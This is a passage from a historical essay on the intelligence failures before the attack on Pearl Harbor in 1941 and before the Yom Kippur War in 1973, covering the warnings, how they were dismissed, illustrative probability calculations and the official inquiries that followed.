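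The Americans called the decoded diplomatic messages MAGIC. Couriers carried them in locked briefcases to a handful of senior officials, waited while they read, then took the messages back and burned them. *Surprise at Pearl Harbor* (Slackman, 1981), a study for the National Park Service, points out that no policymaker could therefore study the messages as a set. Kimmel received some of the contents in paraphrase. The Army sent Short none, because it did not trust its own codes to protect them.

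Edwin Layton, Kimmel's intelligence officer, later argued that Kimmel and Short could have predicted the attack if Washington had given Hawaii a machine for reading PURPLE. But Joseph Rochefort, who ran the Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii, thought a machine would not have materially changed any decision there, according to Station HYPO (2018), a website about that unit. American forces in the Philippines did have a machine. They also learned of the attack on Hawaii about nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached them, and they were still unprepared.

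### Warnings from January to October

The earliest warning was a rumour that Japan planned a mass surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in case of trouble with the United States. Joseph Grew reported it in a cable of 27 January, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1941). It came from another diplomat in Tokyo, whom the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* identifies as the Peruvian minister. He had heard it from many quarters, including a Japanese one, though he thought the plan seemed fantastic.

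Naval intelligence forwarded the report to Kimmel a few days later, adding that it did not believe the rumour and that Japan did not appear to be planning any move against Pearl Harbor in the foreseeable future. The dismissal was more reasonable than it now looks, because the report was third-hand. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had only begun to work out the attack that month, and the Japanese naval staff did not accept his plan until the autumn.

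American officers thought such an attack could happen. Kimmel himself wrote to Stark on 18 February that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor by submarines, aircraft or both was a possibility. On 31 March the two officers responsible for the air defence of Hawaii, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, signed the U.S. Army and Navy's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They judged that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, was an air attack from one or more carriers, which would probably approach within 300 miles of the island. They thought an attack at dawn would have a high probability of achieving complete surprise, whatever patrols the defenders were flying.

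Martin and Bellinger foresaw the form of the December attack almost exactly, but they wrote about what Japan could do and did not predict that it would. They explained that daily air searches of the sea in every direction would make surprise less likely, but that Hawaii had the planes and crews to keep this up only for a very short period. They therefore ruled out such patrols unless other intelligence showed that a raid was probable within rather narrow time limits. The defence of Hawaii depended on tactical warning, although they had written in the same document that Japanese raiders might arrive without any.

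Kimmel testified in 1944 that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an air attack on Pearl Harbor. His own letters and agreements with the Army had put air attack first among the dangers, so he knew that Japan could attack from the air, but he had seen nothing to show that it was about to. The Army Pearl Harbor Board wrongly treated his testimony as contradicting those documents in *Critical Period*, a chapter of its report on the attack.

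The evidence that now looks most damning is a message of 24 September in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the Pearl Harbor anchorage into smaller areas and report which ships were in each. American codebreakers read it in October. Officers in Washington took it as a sign that Japanese intelligence was being thorough or wanted shorter telegrams. According to Slackman, they also thought it unimportant because American war plans called for the fleet to leave harbour as soon as war broke out. Nobody sent the message to Kimmel, who later said it would have alerted him.

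Kahn defends the officers in Washington by pointing out that Japanese consulates reported on ships everywhere. Between 1 August and 6 December, the Americans intercepted 59 such messages about the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. This is a good reason not to be alarmed by ship reports in general, but it does less to explain why the officers weren't alarmed by Tokyo's request for a grid of Pearl Harbor, since Kahn does not say that Tokyo asked for one of any other harbour. On 15 November, Tokyo told the Honolulu consulate that, because relations with the United States were critical, it should report on ships twice a week, but at irregular times. The Navy did not finish decoding that message until 3 December.

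### The war warning and the alert against sabotage

On 27 November Stark sent Kimmel and the commander of the Asiatic Fleet a message that began by telling them to consider it a war warning. In the message, preserved as the Chief of Naval Operations' *Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), Stark wrote that negotiations had ceased and that he expected an aggressive Japanese move within a few days. Japanese troop numbers and naval movements indicated a landing in the Philippines, Thailand or the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land between Thailand and Malaya), or possibly Borneo. He ordered a defensive deployment but did not mention Hawaii as a target.

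There was good evidence for that list. On 2 December, for example, the commander of the Asiatic Fleet reported 21 transport ships at anchor in Camranh Bay, in Indochina, and three submarines heading south (CINCAF, 1941). *More to the Story* (Stobie, 2007) argues that historians have given American intelligence too little credit for the warning. Japan attacked Malaya, Thailand and the Philippines on the first day of the war and landed in Borneo about a week later. Fighting in Malaya began almost two hours before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The warning was accurate about the main Japanese advance, but it did not mention Hong Kong, Guam, Wake, Midway or Hawaii, which Japan also attacked on the first day (Stobie, 2007).

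An attack on Hawaii seemed improbable because everything Japan needed lay in the other direction. A Japanese fleet would have to cross thousands of miles of ocean unnoticed and then attack one of the most heavily defended American bases. American planners also doubted that Japan would start a war with the United States if it could avoid one. Stark wrote to Kimmel on 17 October that he did not believe the Japanese were going to "sail into us". Layton recalled about fifty reports during 1941, including several from Stark, predicting that Japan would invade the Soviet Union.

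On 27 November the War Department separately warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. It ordered him to carry out reconnaissance but not to alarm the civilian population, and said that the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. The same day Miles (1941), the head of Army intelligence, told Short's headquarters that talks were apparently deadlocked, that sabotage and espionage were "probable" and that hostilities were "also possible".

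Short concluded that the danger to Hawaii was sabotage. Army intelligence there already focused almost exclusively on internal security, and many officers distrusted the islands' large population of Japanese descent. Short ordered the lowest of his three alert levels. His men parked the aircraft close together so that a few guards could watch them, which also made the planes easy to bomb. The aircraft needed four hours' notice to fly, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*.

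Short told Washington within hours that he had alerted his command against sabotage. War Department officers should have seen that he had not prepared for an attack from outside, but nobody corrected him, and he took their silence for approval. Marshall later testified, as the newspaper report *Pearl Harbour Attacks* records, that Short had received a definite alert order and that a high officer should carry out such a command. Marshall also accepted responsibility for his staff's actions.

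The Army and Navy in Hawaii each relied on the other to guard against an air attack, and neither commander asked whether the other was doing so. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army had put its radar, anti-aircraft guns and fighters on alert.

Like Stalin, American leaders worried about provoking an attack. In an earlier alert, on 24 November, Admiral Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, asked for the utmost secrecy to avoid complicating a tense situation or prompting Japan to act. Stark still wanted his commanders to prepare, whereas Stalin held his back. But an officer who must prepare for war without alarming anyone will find it easier to post guards than to put a garrison on full alert.

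### The last week

In the first days of December the Americans learned that Japanese embassies and consulates were destroying their codes and confidential papers. Army and Navy experts later testified overwhelmingly that this meant war. Kimmel knew about the destruction but did not think it important enough to change his plans.

Japanese warships had meanwhile changed their radio call signs on 1 December, only a month after the previous change, instead of the usual six. The next day Layton told Kimmel that he had no reliable information on four of Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were in home waters, according to the Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the evidence Congress gathered. The carriers had also disappeared from radio traffic in February and July, and both times analysts had correctly guessed that they were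 near Japan. In December the four carriers were on their way to Hawaii with two others, in radio silence.

On 6 December the FBI gave military intelligence in Hawaii the transcript of a telephone call between a member of the Mori family in Honolulu and someone in Japan. The caller in Japan asked about daily flights, searchlights and ships in the harbour. The two also talked about flowers, which investigators suspected was a code. An intelligence officer took the transcript to Short that evening and told him an FBI agent was alarmed. Short and his intelligence chief replied that the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". Navy officers wanted linguists to study the call further, and Kimmel did not see the transcript until after the attack.

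Japan's last diplomatic message before the attack was a fourteen-part reply to American proposals. Codebreakers had most of it by the evening of 6 December and the last part the next morning. According to Slackman, Roosevelt read the last part about three hours before the attack and remarked that the Japanese seemed about to break off negotiations. Japan separately instructed its ambassadors to deliver the reply at 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii.

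When Marshall saw this instruction, he sent the Pacific commanders a new warning, saying that he did not know what the hour meant but that they should be on the alert. He avoided the telephone for fear the Japanese would learn that the Americans were reading their messages. Because of trouble with the Army's radio link, the warning to Hawaii went by commercial telegraph and reached Short about seven hours after the attack.

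The first physical contact with the enemy came earlier that morning, between 6.33 and 6.45, when the destroyer *Ward* and a patrol plane sank a small submarine in the prohibited area off Pearl Harbor. The report reached the naval base watch officer at 7.12. Kimmel heard of it but waited for confirmation because there had been many false submarine contacts. Soon after seven, two soldiers at an Army radar station detected a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. The lieutenant who took their call knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry about it.

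The submarine and the radar contact were real tactical warnings, but the men who received them each had another explanation based on something true. They also had less than an hour before the attack. Faster action would have let some ships close their watertight doors and some gunners reach their guns, but most of the Army's aircraft could not have taken off in time.

### Signals, noise and missing evidence

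In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the most influential explanation of the surprise, using two terms from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to what the enemy is going to do. Noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had the relevant evidence before the attack but missed it because they also had so much irrelevant evidence. Signals became easy to pick out only after the attack, when everyone knew which ones mattered.

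This fits much of what happened. A message about ships in Pearl Harbor arrived among dozens about ships elsewhere, and the missing carriers were one item among many reports of convoys steaming south. The convoy reports were accurate signals for an officer in Manila or Singapore, and noise only for someone worrying about Hawaii.

Kahn rejects Wohlstetter's explanation. "There were no true signals, no clear indications of the attack," he writes. No Japanese message that the Americans could read mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and the attacking ships never received a radio message naming it. To discover the plan, the Americans would have needed a spy high in the Japanese government, regular flights over Japan or a solution to JN25b. The political scientist Ariel Levite, in a 1987 book comparing Pearl Harbor with the later Battle of Midway, argued that the Americans lacked good intelligence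 about the Japanese plan. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) supports this account by describing how the Japanese combined deception, radio intelligence, secure codes and operational secrecy to bring their carriers to Hawaii undetected.

The Americans intercepted some relevant Japanese naval messages before the attack but decoded them only afterwards. Fred Parker, a retired intelligence analyst, went through them and found one giving the order "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208", which referred to 8 December, the date in Japan when the attack took place. Others placed an oil tanker on what became the fleet's route home. Parker thinks that together the messages would have pointed to Pearl Harbor. Kahn calls this hindsight, and it is true that none of them named the target. Because they were decoded too late, they do not show that anyone overlooked a warning. Diplomatic messages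 also gave Marshall no timely warning, according to a letter of his quoted in the newspaper report *Pearl Harbour Muddle*. He wrote that the decoded messages contained nothing about Japanese intentions towards Hawaii until the last one before the attack, which reached him a day late.

Probabilities help to settle the dispute. Suppose an analyst in early December is certain that war will begin within days, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it will include a raid on Hawaii. (These numbers are invented.) The burning of codes, the deadlines for negotiations and the fourteen-part message are about as likely with a raid as without one, so they leave the estimate at 5 per cent. Now suppose the request for a grid is three times as likely if Japan is planning a raid, and the disappearance of the carriers is twice as likely. If the two are independent, the odds change as follows:

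$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3 \times 2 = \frac{6}{19}$$

This is a probability of 24 per cent. An analyst who had both items, ignored the noise and gave both items generous weight would probably still have expected no raid. Kahn is right about prediction, but he goes too far in saying there were no true signals, because evidence that raises the probability of a raid from 5 to 24 per cent is useful. Wohlstetter's account explains well why nobody in Washington combined that evidence.

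A commander can be right to take precautions against an attack he thinks unlikely. By the same comparison of cost and loss as in Stalin's case, a 24 per cent chance of attack justifies any precaution that would save a little more than three times its cost. Even at 5 per cent, the precaution only has to save more than nineteen times its cost. Running the radar all day and keeping some fighters ready would easily have met that standard. Daily searches in every direction might not have, since they would have worn out the aircraft that Kimmel needed once war began.

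Erik Dahl takes a position between the two sides. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he holds that the Americans lacked tactical intelligence before Pearl Harbor and that their leaders were unreceptive to the intelligence they did have.

### What the inquiries found

Government bodies investigated the attack at least nine times. The first inquiry, which reported in January 1942, blamed Kimmel and Short. Later Army and Navy reports shifted much of the blame to Washington. Congress then set up a joint committee, which heard 44 witnesses between November 1945 and May 1946 and published its conclusions that summer.

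Eight of the committee's ten members signed the majority report, which Piacine (1997) quotes at length in *Pearl Harbor*. The committee found that virtually everyone was surprised that Japan struck Pearl Harbor when it did, but that officers in Washington and Hawaii knew an air attack was possible and war was imminent. It also found that Kimmel and Short had failed to coordinate their defences, share intelligence, fly the patrols they could or prepare for all kinds of attack. It called these failures "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty".

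The committee also criticised Washington. It said the War Department should have told Short that his sabotage alert was inadequate. It also said intelligence and planning officers should have considered what the request for the grid meant, sent it to Hawaii, and been ready to act on the one o'clock instruction. The committee did not accept that the harbour messages amounted to a bombing plan. Two Republican senators, Owen Brewster and Homer Ferguson, called the majority's conclusions illogical and wrote that the record was far from complete, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack*.

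The majority mostly judged the commanders by whether they had prepared, not whether they had predicted the attack, which seems fair. It was harsher on Kimmel over the burning of the codes, whose meaning it thought should have been obvious to him. But the burning was a sign that war was near, which Stark had already told him, not that it would reach Hawaii. Piacine, a career intelligence officer who admits that talk of an intelligence failure annoyed him, goes further than the committee and mainly blames poor leadership and confused command. The division of labour between Short and Kimmel supports this, though better leaders would still not have known about the Japanese plan.

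A few writers have claimed that Roosevelt knew of the attack and let it happen to bring the United States into the war on Britain's side. Their best-known evidence concerns the "winds" code. In November Tokyo told its diplomats that a false weather forecast, "east wind rain", would mean that relations with the United States were in danger. Captain Laurance Safford, who had headed the Navy's codebreakers, insisted that the Americans picked up the forecast on 4 December and that someone then removed it from the files. Almost nobody else supported him, and the forecast would have revealed nothing about Hawaii anyway. The writer John Toland found radio operators who remembered hearing signals from northwest of Hawaii before the attack, but the Japanese fleet kept radio silence and American listening stations heard nothing from it.

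Historians reject the claim that Roosevelt knew of the attack in advance mainly because no document or testimony shows that he did. Slackman notes that even the claim's strongest supporters rely on inference. The fact that Roosevelt benefited politically from the attack is not evidence that he wanted it. He could also have gone to war if the Japanese had attacked a fleet that was ready for them.

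### Who dismissed what

Roosevelt, Marshall and Stark had strategic warning of war and believed it, but nobody gave them a warning about Hawaii in December that they could have dismissed. Most of the information that would have identified the target was never collected or was in codes that had not been broken. The request for the grid did not reach Hawaii because analysts did not see its importance.

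Kimmel and Short come closer to the usual picture of leaders who ignore warnings. They had been told that war was imminent, and their own air officers had described how a raid would come. Short did act on the warning, but he prepared for the wrong danger. He plainly dismissed the Mori call, though all he had was an ambiguous transcript and an FBI agent's alarm, with no assessment that an attack was coming.

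The war warning may have made Hawaii feel safer. On 17 November Grew cabled from Tokyo that Japan would probably exploit surprise, and that Washington should not rely on the embassy to give notice of an attack. A week later Stark told his commanders that a surprise move "in any direction" was possible. Neither man knew where Japan would strike. The war warning, which Stark sent on 27 November, listed likely targets, and an officer in Hawaii could reasonably notice that all of them were thousands of miles away.

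## Israel's "Concept" and the attack of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together at two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula and Syria wanted to recover the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, an essay by the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel, 1,400 Syrian tanks faced 177 Israeli ones on the Golan, and five Egyptian infantry divisions faced 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts along the Suez Canal. Israel turned back both attacks within three weeks, but 2,656 Israelis died.

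In 1973 Israel had the kinds of sources the Americans had lacked before Pearl Harbor. It had a spy close to the Egyptian president, it photographed the Egyptian and Syrian armies from the air, and it knew Egypt's plan of attack. Yet on 5 October its intelligence service still thought war unlikely, and Israel did not begin a large call-up of reserves until the morning of the attack.

Golda Meir was prime minister, Moshe Dayan was defence minister and Lieutenant General David Elazar was chief of staff. Major General Eli Zeira headed Aman, the military intelligence directorate responsible for the national assessment of the risk of war. Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev ran Aman's research. Zvi Zamir headed the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, which recruited spies but had no authority to assess what they reported.

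### Two conditions for war

Aman relied on an assumption that Israelis came to call the Concept. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, set it out as two claims:

1. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and in particular to paralyse the Israeli air force by attacking its main airfields.
2. Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

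Egypt did not have that air power, so according to the Concept neither country would attack.

The first claim rested on excellent evidence. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, offered his services to the Mossad in London in 1969 and later became a close aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan supplied scores of secret documents, including the complete organisation of the Egyptian army and its detailed plans for crossing the canal. He reported that Sadat would not fight without long-range fighter-bombers, to hit Israeli aircraft on the ground, and Scud missiles, to deter Israel from bombing Cairo by threatening Tel Aviv. The Soviet Union would have to provide both. For some time, this was what Sadat thought.

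Israeli officials then broadened the Concept. According to Brookings, they reasoned that any Arab offensive was doomed, so the Arabs would not start one for years. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996) cites an Israeli estimate that the Arabs would not be ready for war until 1975, and Dayan's statement in July 1973 that he expected no general war for ten years.

During 1972 Sadat gave up his plan to reconquer the Sinai and decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he already had. His army would cross the canal and take a strip of the Sinai, protected by Soviet anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*, he hoped that if his troops held some territory for even a few days, the superpowers would step in and force both sides to negotiate, even if Egypt lost the battle. Long-range bombers were necessary for reconquering the Sinai, but not for this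 limited war. The first claim of the Concept had been true of Sadat's earlier plan, and Aman went on applying it after he had dropped that plan.

Some evidence of the change reached Israel. After April 1973 Marwan told the Mossad that Sadat now thought the missiles gave enough cover to advance five miles into the Sinai. Zamir later said he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Zeira denied this. In August the Soviet Union delivered a brigade of Scuds to Egypt, so one of the two missing weapons had arrived anyway.

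Nobody outside Aman was responsible for checking whether the Concept was still true. The Agranat Commission found that only Aman's assessment reached the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet. Zeira had held his post for only a year and had inherited the Concept from his predecessor's staff. Shalev, who had been in charge of research since 1967, testified that he had been willing to re-examine the Concept from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it. The Concept also seemed reliable because it had predicted peace and peace had continued, but this was weak evidence, since nearly every other theory about Egypt also predicted mostly quiet months.

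Israel's defence plans depended on Aman being right. Reservists made up four fifths of the army and needed about two days to mobilise and reach the front. According to Chorev, Zeira assured the general staff that he could give enough warning for an orderly call-up, and Israeli plans assumed more than 48 hours' notice. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Chorev points out that nobody outside the intelligence services had the knowledge to check it.

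### The alert that ended quietly

In April 1973 Marwan sent his Mossad handler a code word meaning war was imminent. Zamir flew to London, where Marwan told him the war would begin in mid-May and that Algerian and Libyan aircraft were moving to Egypt to support it. These were the kind of longer-range aircraft the Concept required. Zeira and Shalev nevertheless told the cabinet that the probability of an attack was "very low".

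Dayan and Elazar prepared for war anyway. During the Blue-White alert, the army called up some reserves and moved a few units forward, but no attack came. Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), and from then on neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his judgment.

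It emerged after the war that Zeira had been right for the wrong reason. Sadat had meant to attack in May, but the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, asked him to wait because the Syrian army needed several months to learn to use the anti-aircraft missiles and tanks that the Soviet Union had promised. Like Colonel Oster in 1940, Marwan had correctly reported a plan that the attacker then postponed. After Egypt's exercise that spring, much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal.

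The quiet May was only weak evidence for the Concept. It was certain if the Concept was right, but it still had a probability of about 0.44 if the Concept was wrong and Egypt did plan to attack in May, going by the share of planned dates that attackers postponed in the study Grabo cites. The likelihood ratio in favour of the Concept is therefore about 2.3 (1/0.44), and lower if Egypt might have been planning to attack in another month. A leader who had thought the Concept 80 per cent likely should have raised that to 90 per cent at most. Dayan and Elazar seem to have raised their confidence by much more, since they had overruled Zeira in the spring but hardly questioned him in the autumn.

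### King Hussein's visit

On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see Meir. Jordan was officially at war with Israel, but Hussein had been meeting Israeli leaders for years. He had just come from a summit in Cairo with Sadat and Assad.

People still dispute what Hussein told Meir. When Israeli newspapers revealed the meeting in 1993, they reported that he had explicitly warned of a joint attack and that she had failed to heed him. Hussein, who did not want Arabs to see him as a traitor, maintained that he knew nothing until his bodyguards told him the war had begun. Brookings places the truth between these versions. Sadat and Assad had kept Hussein out of their secret planning, but they had asked him whether Jordan would join an attack. Jordan also had a spy who commanded a Syrian division. Hussein was therefore in an unusually good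 position to warn Meir, and he told her that the Syrian army was already in "pre-jump positions". When she asked whether Egypt would fight alongside Syria, he answered, "I think they will cooperate." His warning was strategic and gave no date.

Meir telephoned Dayan at about midnight, and he promised to reinforce the Golan. The next day Zeira and Shalev dismissed the warning as too vague and probably guesswork. Dayan agreed and thought Hussein was exaggerating, but he went to inspect the Golan and ordered tanks there from the Seventh Armoured Brigade. The rest of the brigade followed on 5 October, and together they doubled Israel's tank strength on the heights. Brookings credits these reinforcements with saving the Golan. Dayan took this precaution even though he disbelieved the warning, whereas Kimmel and Short took no such precaution against an air attack.

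Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran Aman's Jordan desk, had listened to the conversation from a back room. He told Shalev that war was coming with both Egypt and Syria, and Shalev called him an alarmist.

Aman could have used the Concept itself to reach Keniezer's conclusion. If Syria would attack only together with Egypt, then good evidence that Syria was about to attack was also evidence that Egypt was. Instead, Aman was sure that Egypt was not ready, so it inferred that the Syrians must be doing something else. Both inferences are logically valid. To choose between them, Aman should have compared the evidence about Syria with the evidence that Egypt was not ready, but it does not seem to have done so.

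On 30 September the CIA passed on another report from Hussein, based on his Syrian source, that five Syrian divisions were ready to attack at twilight. The Israelis told the CIA not to worry, and American intelligence mostly accepted this. James Schlesinger, then the US defence secretary, later said, "The U.S. mind set was the Israelis know best." American agreement with Aman therefore gave almost no additional reason for calm.

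### The build-up and its explanations

Egypt announced a military exercise along the canal for 1 to 7 October. It called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the front. Egypt had held similar exercises before without going to war, and Aman concluded that this was another exercise.

The Egyptians hid their plan mainly by telling hardly anyone. Israel later questioned about 4,000 captured Egyptian soldiers and found that only one had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th. Ninety-five per cent learned of it on the morning of the attack. Until then, an Egyptian officer could talk freely on the radio about the exercise and believe what he was saying, so intercepted conversations would sound the same whether or not a war was coming.

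Some Israeli officers were still suspicious. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) notes that the Soviet Union, which had armed and trained the Egyptian army, had used an exercise as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. On 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, argued in memoranda that the exercise concealed preparations for war. Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, the command's intelligence officer, accepted Aman's view and did not send the memoranda on to Siman-Tov's superiors in Tel Aviv.

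The heads of intelligence in the navy and in Northern Command also thought that war was coming. They had less access to secret sources than Aman's analysts did, and Northern Command's intelligence officer did not know about Hussein's visit. This limited access may have helped them, because they depended less on the reports behind the Concept. They also knew what ships and tanks normally did in their own areas.

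Meir had been abroad for most of the week after Hussein's visit. Gunmen from al-Saiqa, a Palestinian group that Syria controlled, had seized Soviet Jewish emigrants on a train to Austria, and she went to Vienna to persuade the Austrian government to keep the transit route open. Syria may have intended the seizure as a distraction, though nobody has shown that it did. She returned on 2 October and met Dayan and a few others the next day.

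Zeira was ill, so Shalev spoke for Aman. Nobody had invited Zamir. Shalev had to explain photographs that showed 850 Syrian tanks near the Golan, up from 250 during the scare in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. He said that the Syrians were afraid of an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down 13 of their fighters on 13 September, and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise. He reminded Meir that Aman had been right in May, and again called the risk of war low. Meir shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

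On 5 October Soviet transport aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet advisers and diplomats from Egypt and Syria. Sadat and Assad had told the Soviet ambassadors that war was imminent. Israel intercepted a telephone call reporting that the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow had said the Soviets were leaving because they expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack. A military exercise would not have required evacuating families, and Zeira later testified that the evacuation had troubled him because he could not explain it. That day Dayan approved the highest level of alert for the regular army and air force but did not call up the reserves. A 43-paragraph appraisal by Aman again concluded that the probability of war was low.

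Aman had a separate innocent explanation for almost everything. Each was believable, but all of them had to be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst begins with a 2 per cent chance of war. The Egyptian build-up is twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not, the Syrian build-up three times and the Soviet evacuation ten times. Any one of these alone would leave the probability of war at 17 per cent or less. If they are independent, the three together give

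$$\frac{1}{49} \times 2 \times 3 \times 10 = \frac{60}{49}$$

which is a probability of 55 per cent. An Egyptian exercise would not make the Syrians afraid of Israel, and neither would send Soviet families home, so it was reasonable to treat the explanations as roughly independent. An analyst who disposes of each item before turning to the next will never do this multiplication.

### The last night and the decisions of 6 October

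At 2:30 a.m. on 5 October, Marwan telephoned the Mossad's London station and used the code word for war. Zamir flew to London that morning and met him late that evening. Marwan did not know exactly when the attack would come. A friend had told him that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft to Libya, and he knew from the war plan that an attack would follow within a day. He gave the hour as 6 p.m. because that was the hour in the plan. Egypt and Syria had changed it to 2 p.m. only on 3 October.

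Zamir telephoned Israel before four in the morning. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, he put the chance of an attack at 99 per cent in his full report, leaving 1 per cent in case Sadat changed his mind. When Meir's military secretary woke her with the news, she said, "I knew that this would happen." Zeira also concluded early that morning that war would break out that day.

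Meir met Dayan, Elazar and Zeira at 8.05. Elazar wanted to mobilise widely and strike first. He said a first strike would save many lives, and that the air force could destroy Syria's by noon. Dayan proposed a smaller call-up and rejected a first strike. "Not even five minutes before," he said, according to meeting minutes quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

Meir had no military experience and had to choose between Elazar and Dayan. She sided with Elazar on mobilisation, because if war was coming she wanted Israel to be in the best possible position. She sided with Dayan against striking first. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors that Israel must never let anyone accuse it of starting a war, and Meir expected to need American weapons within days. At 10.15 she promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first. At noon she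 told her ministers that she had been "very drawn" to the idea of a first strike.

Meir fully believed the warning when she refused to strike first, so her refusal should not count as part of the dismissal. She judged that American support was worth more than the military advantage. Given how much Israel came to depend on American arms during the war, she may well have been right.

The sirens sounded during the noon meeting. "So they did surprise us, after all," Meir said. The Agranat Commission found that the four-hour error in the expected time of the attack had also disrupted the deployment of the regular forces, especially along the canal.

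### Devices that nobody had switched on

Israeli leaders also felt safe because they believed Israel was listening to the Egyptian high command through what officials called the "special means of collection". According to a description cited in The Wilson Quarterly, these were battery-operated devices that Israel had attached to telephone and cable connections in the sand outside Cairo. They could pick up calls and telex traffic, and reportedly even conversation in the rooms where the telephones stood.

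A few months before the war, Egypt got hold of one of the devices. Aman feared losing the others and began using them sparingly. According to Israel Hayom, from June 1973 it switched them on only every few weeks, for a few hours of testing, and only Zeira could authorize their use. When the Egyptian exercise began on 1 October, intelligence officers repeatedly begged him to turn them on. He refused until the morning of 6 October. In the days before that, the devices ran for a few hours at most and picked up nothing unusual.

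Dayan and Elazar wrongly thought that the devices were on, so they took the devices' silence as a sign that nothing was happening in Cairo. In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph argues that this misunderstanding explains why leaders with so much information did not mobilise.

Silence from listening devices can be strong evidence that no attack is coming, but only if the devices are switched on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of war, and that working devices would pick up signs of a coming attack nine times out of ten and stay quiet 95 per cent of the time if no attack were coming. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 divided by 0.95, or about 0.1, and the chance of war falls to 4 per cent. If the devices are off, silence is certain either way, and the chance of war should stay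 at 30 per cent. Under the comparison of cost and loss used in Stalin's case, mobilising at 30 per cent is worthwhile if it would save a little more than twice its cost. At 4 per cent, it would have to save more than 22 times its cost.

Zeira's refusal is hard to understand because he relied on the devices too. He told the Agranat Commission that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. He expected them to supply any new facts that would overturn the Concept. But because he believed the Concept, he was confident that no attack was coming and would not risk exposing the devices by using them to check.

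It is less clear whether he lied. Bar-Joseph thinks Zeira never told his superiors the devices were off and may have deceived them. Zeira rejected the criticism. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Adam Raz examines whether Zeira deliberately misled Dayan and Elazar, and how likely the devices were to have given a warning in time. The second question deserves more attention. Very few Egyptians knew about the attack, and those who did had good reason not to discuss it on the telephone, so the devices might have picked up only more talk about an exercise. Even so, the leaders would have been better off knowing that the devices had given no warning because they were switched off.

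### The Agranat Commission

Public anger led Meir's government to set up a commission of inquiry in November 1973, under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The commission published its first report on 1 April 1974, after hearing 58 witnesses in 140 sessions, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*.

The commission placed the main responsibility for the mistaken assessment on Zeira and Shalev, and gave three causes. Aman had clung to the Concept after it was out of date. Zeira had promised a warning he could not be sure of giving. In the last days before the attack, Aman had also received many warning reports and explained them away as signs of a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt. The commission found Zeira frank and outstandingly able, but criticised his great self-confidence and his readiness to act as the final arbiter on intelligence.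 It recommended that both men leave their posts. It also recommended that other agencies produce their own assessments, a reform later writers have debated at length.

The commission also blamed Elazar and called for his removal. It held that the size of the enemy forces gave him reason to recommend a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and that by the morning of 5 October he should have recommended an extensive one, even if he was still unsure what the enemy intended. He had also relied so completely on Aman's promise that the army had no detailed plan for its regular forces alone to stop an attack on both fronts. Like the American committee on Pearl Harbor, the commission mainly judged the commander by his preparations.

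The commission was much gentler with the politicians. It found that Dayan had behaved as one could reasonably expect of a defence minister, because he was not obliged to order more than Zeira and Elazar advised. It praised Meir for mobilising the reserves on the last morning. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1974) predicted that critics would accuse the commission of ignoring political responsibility and making the army a scapegoat. Critics did make those accusations, and Meir resigned that month.

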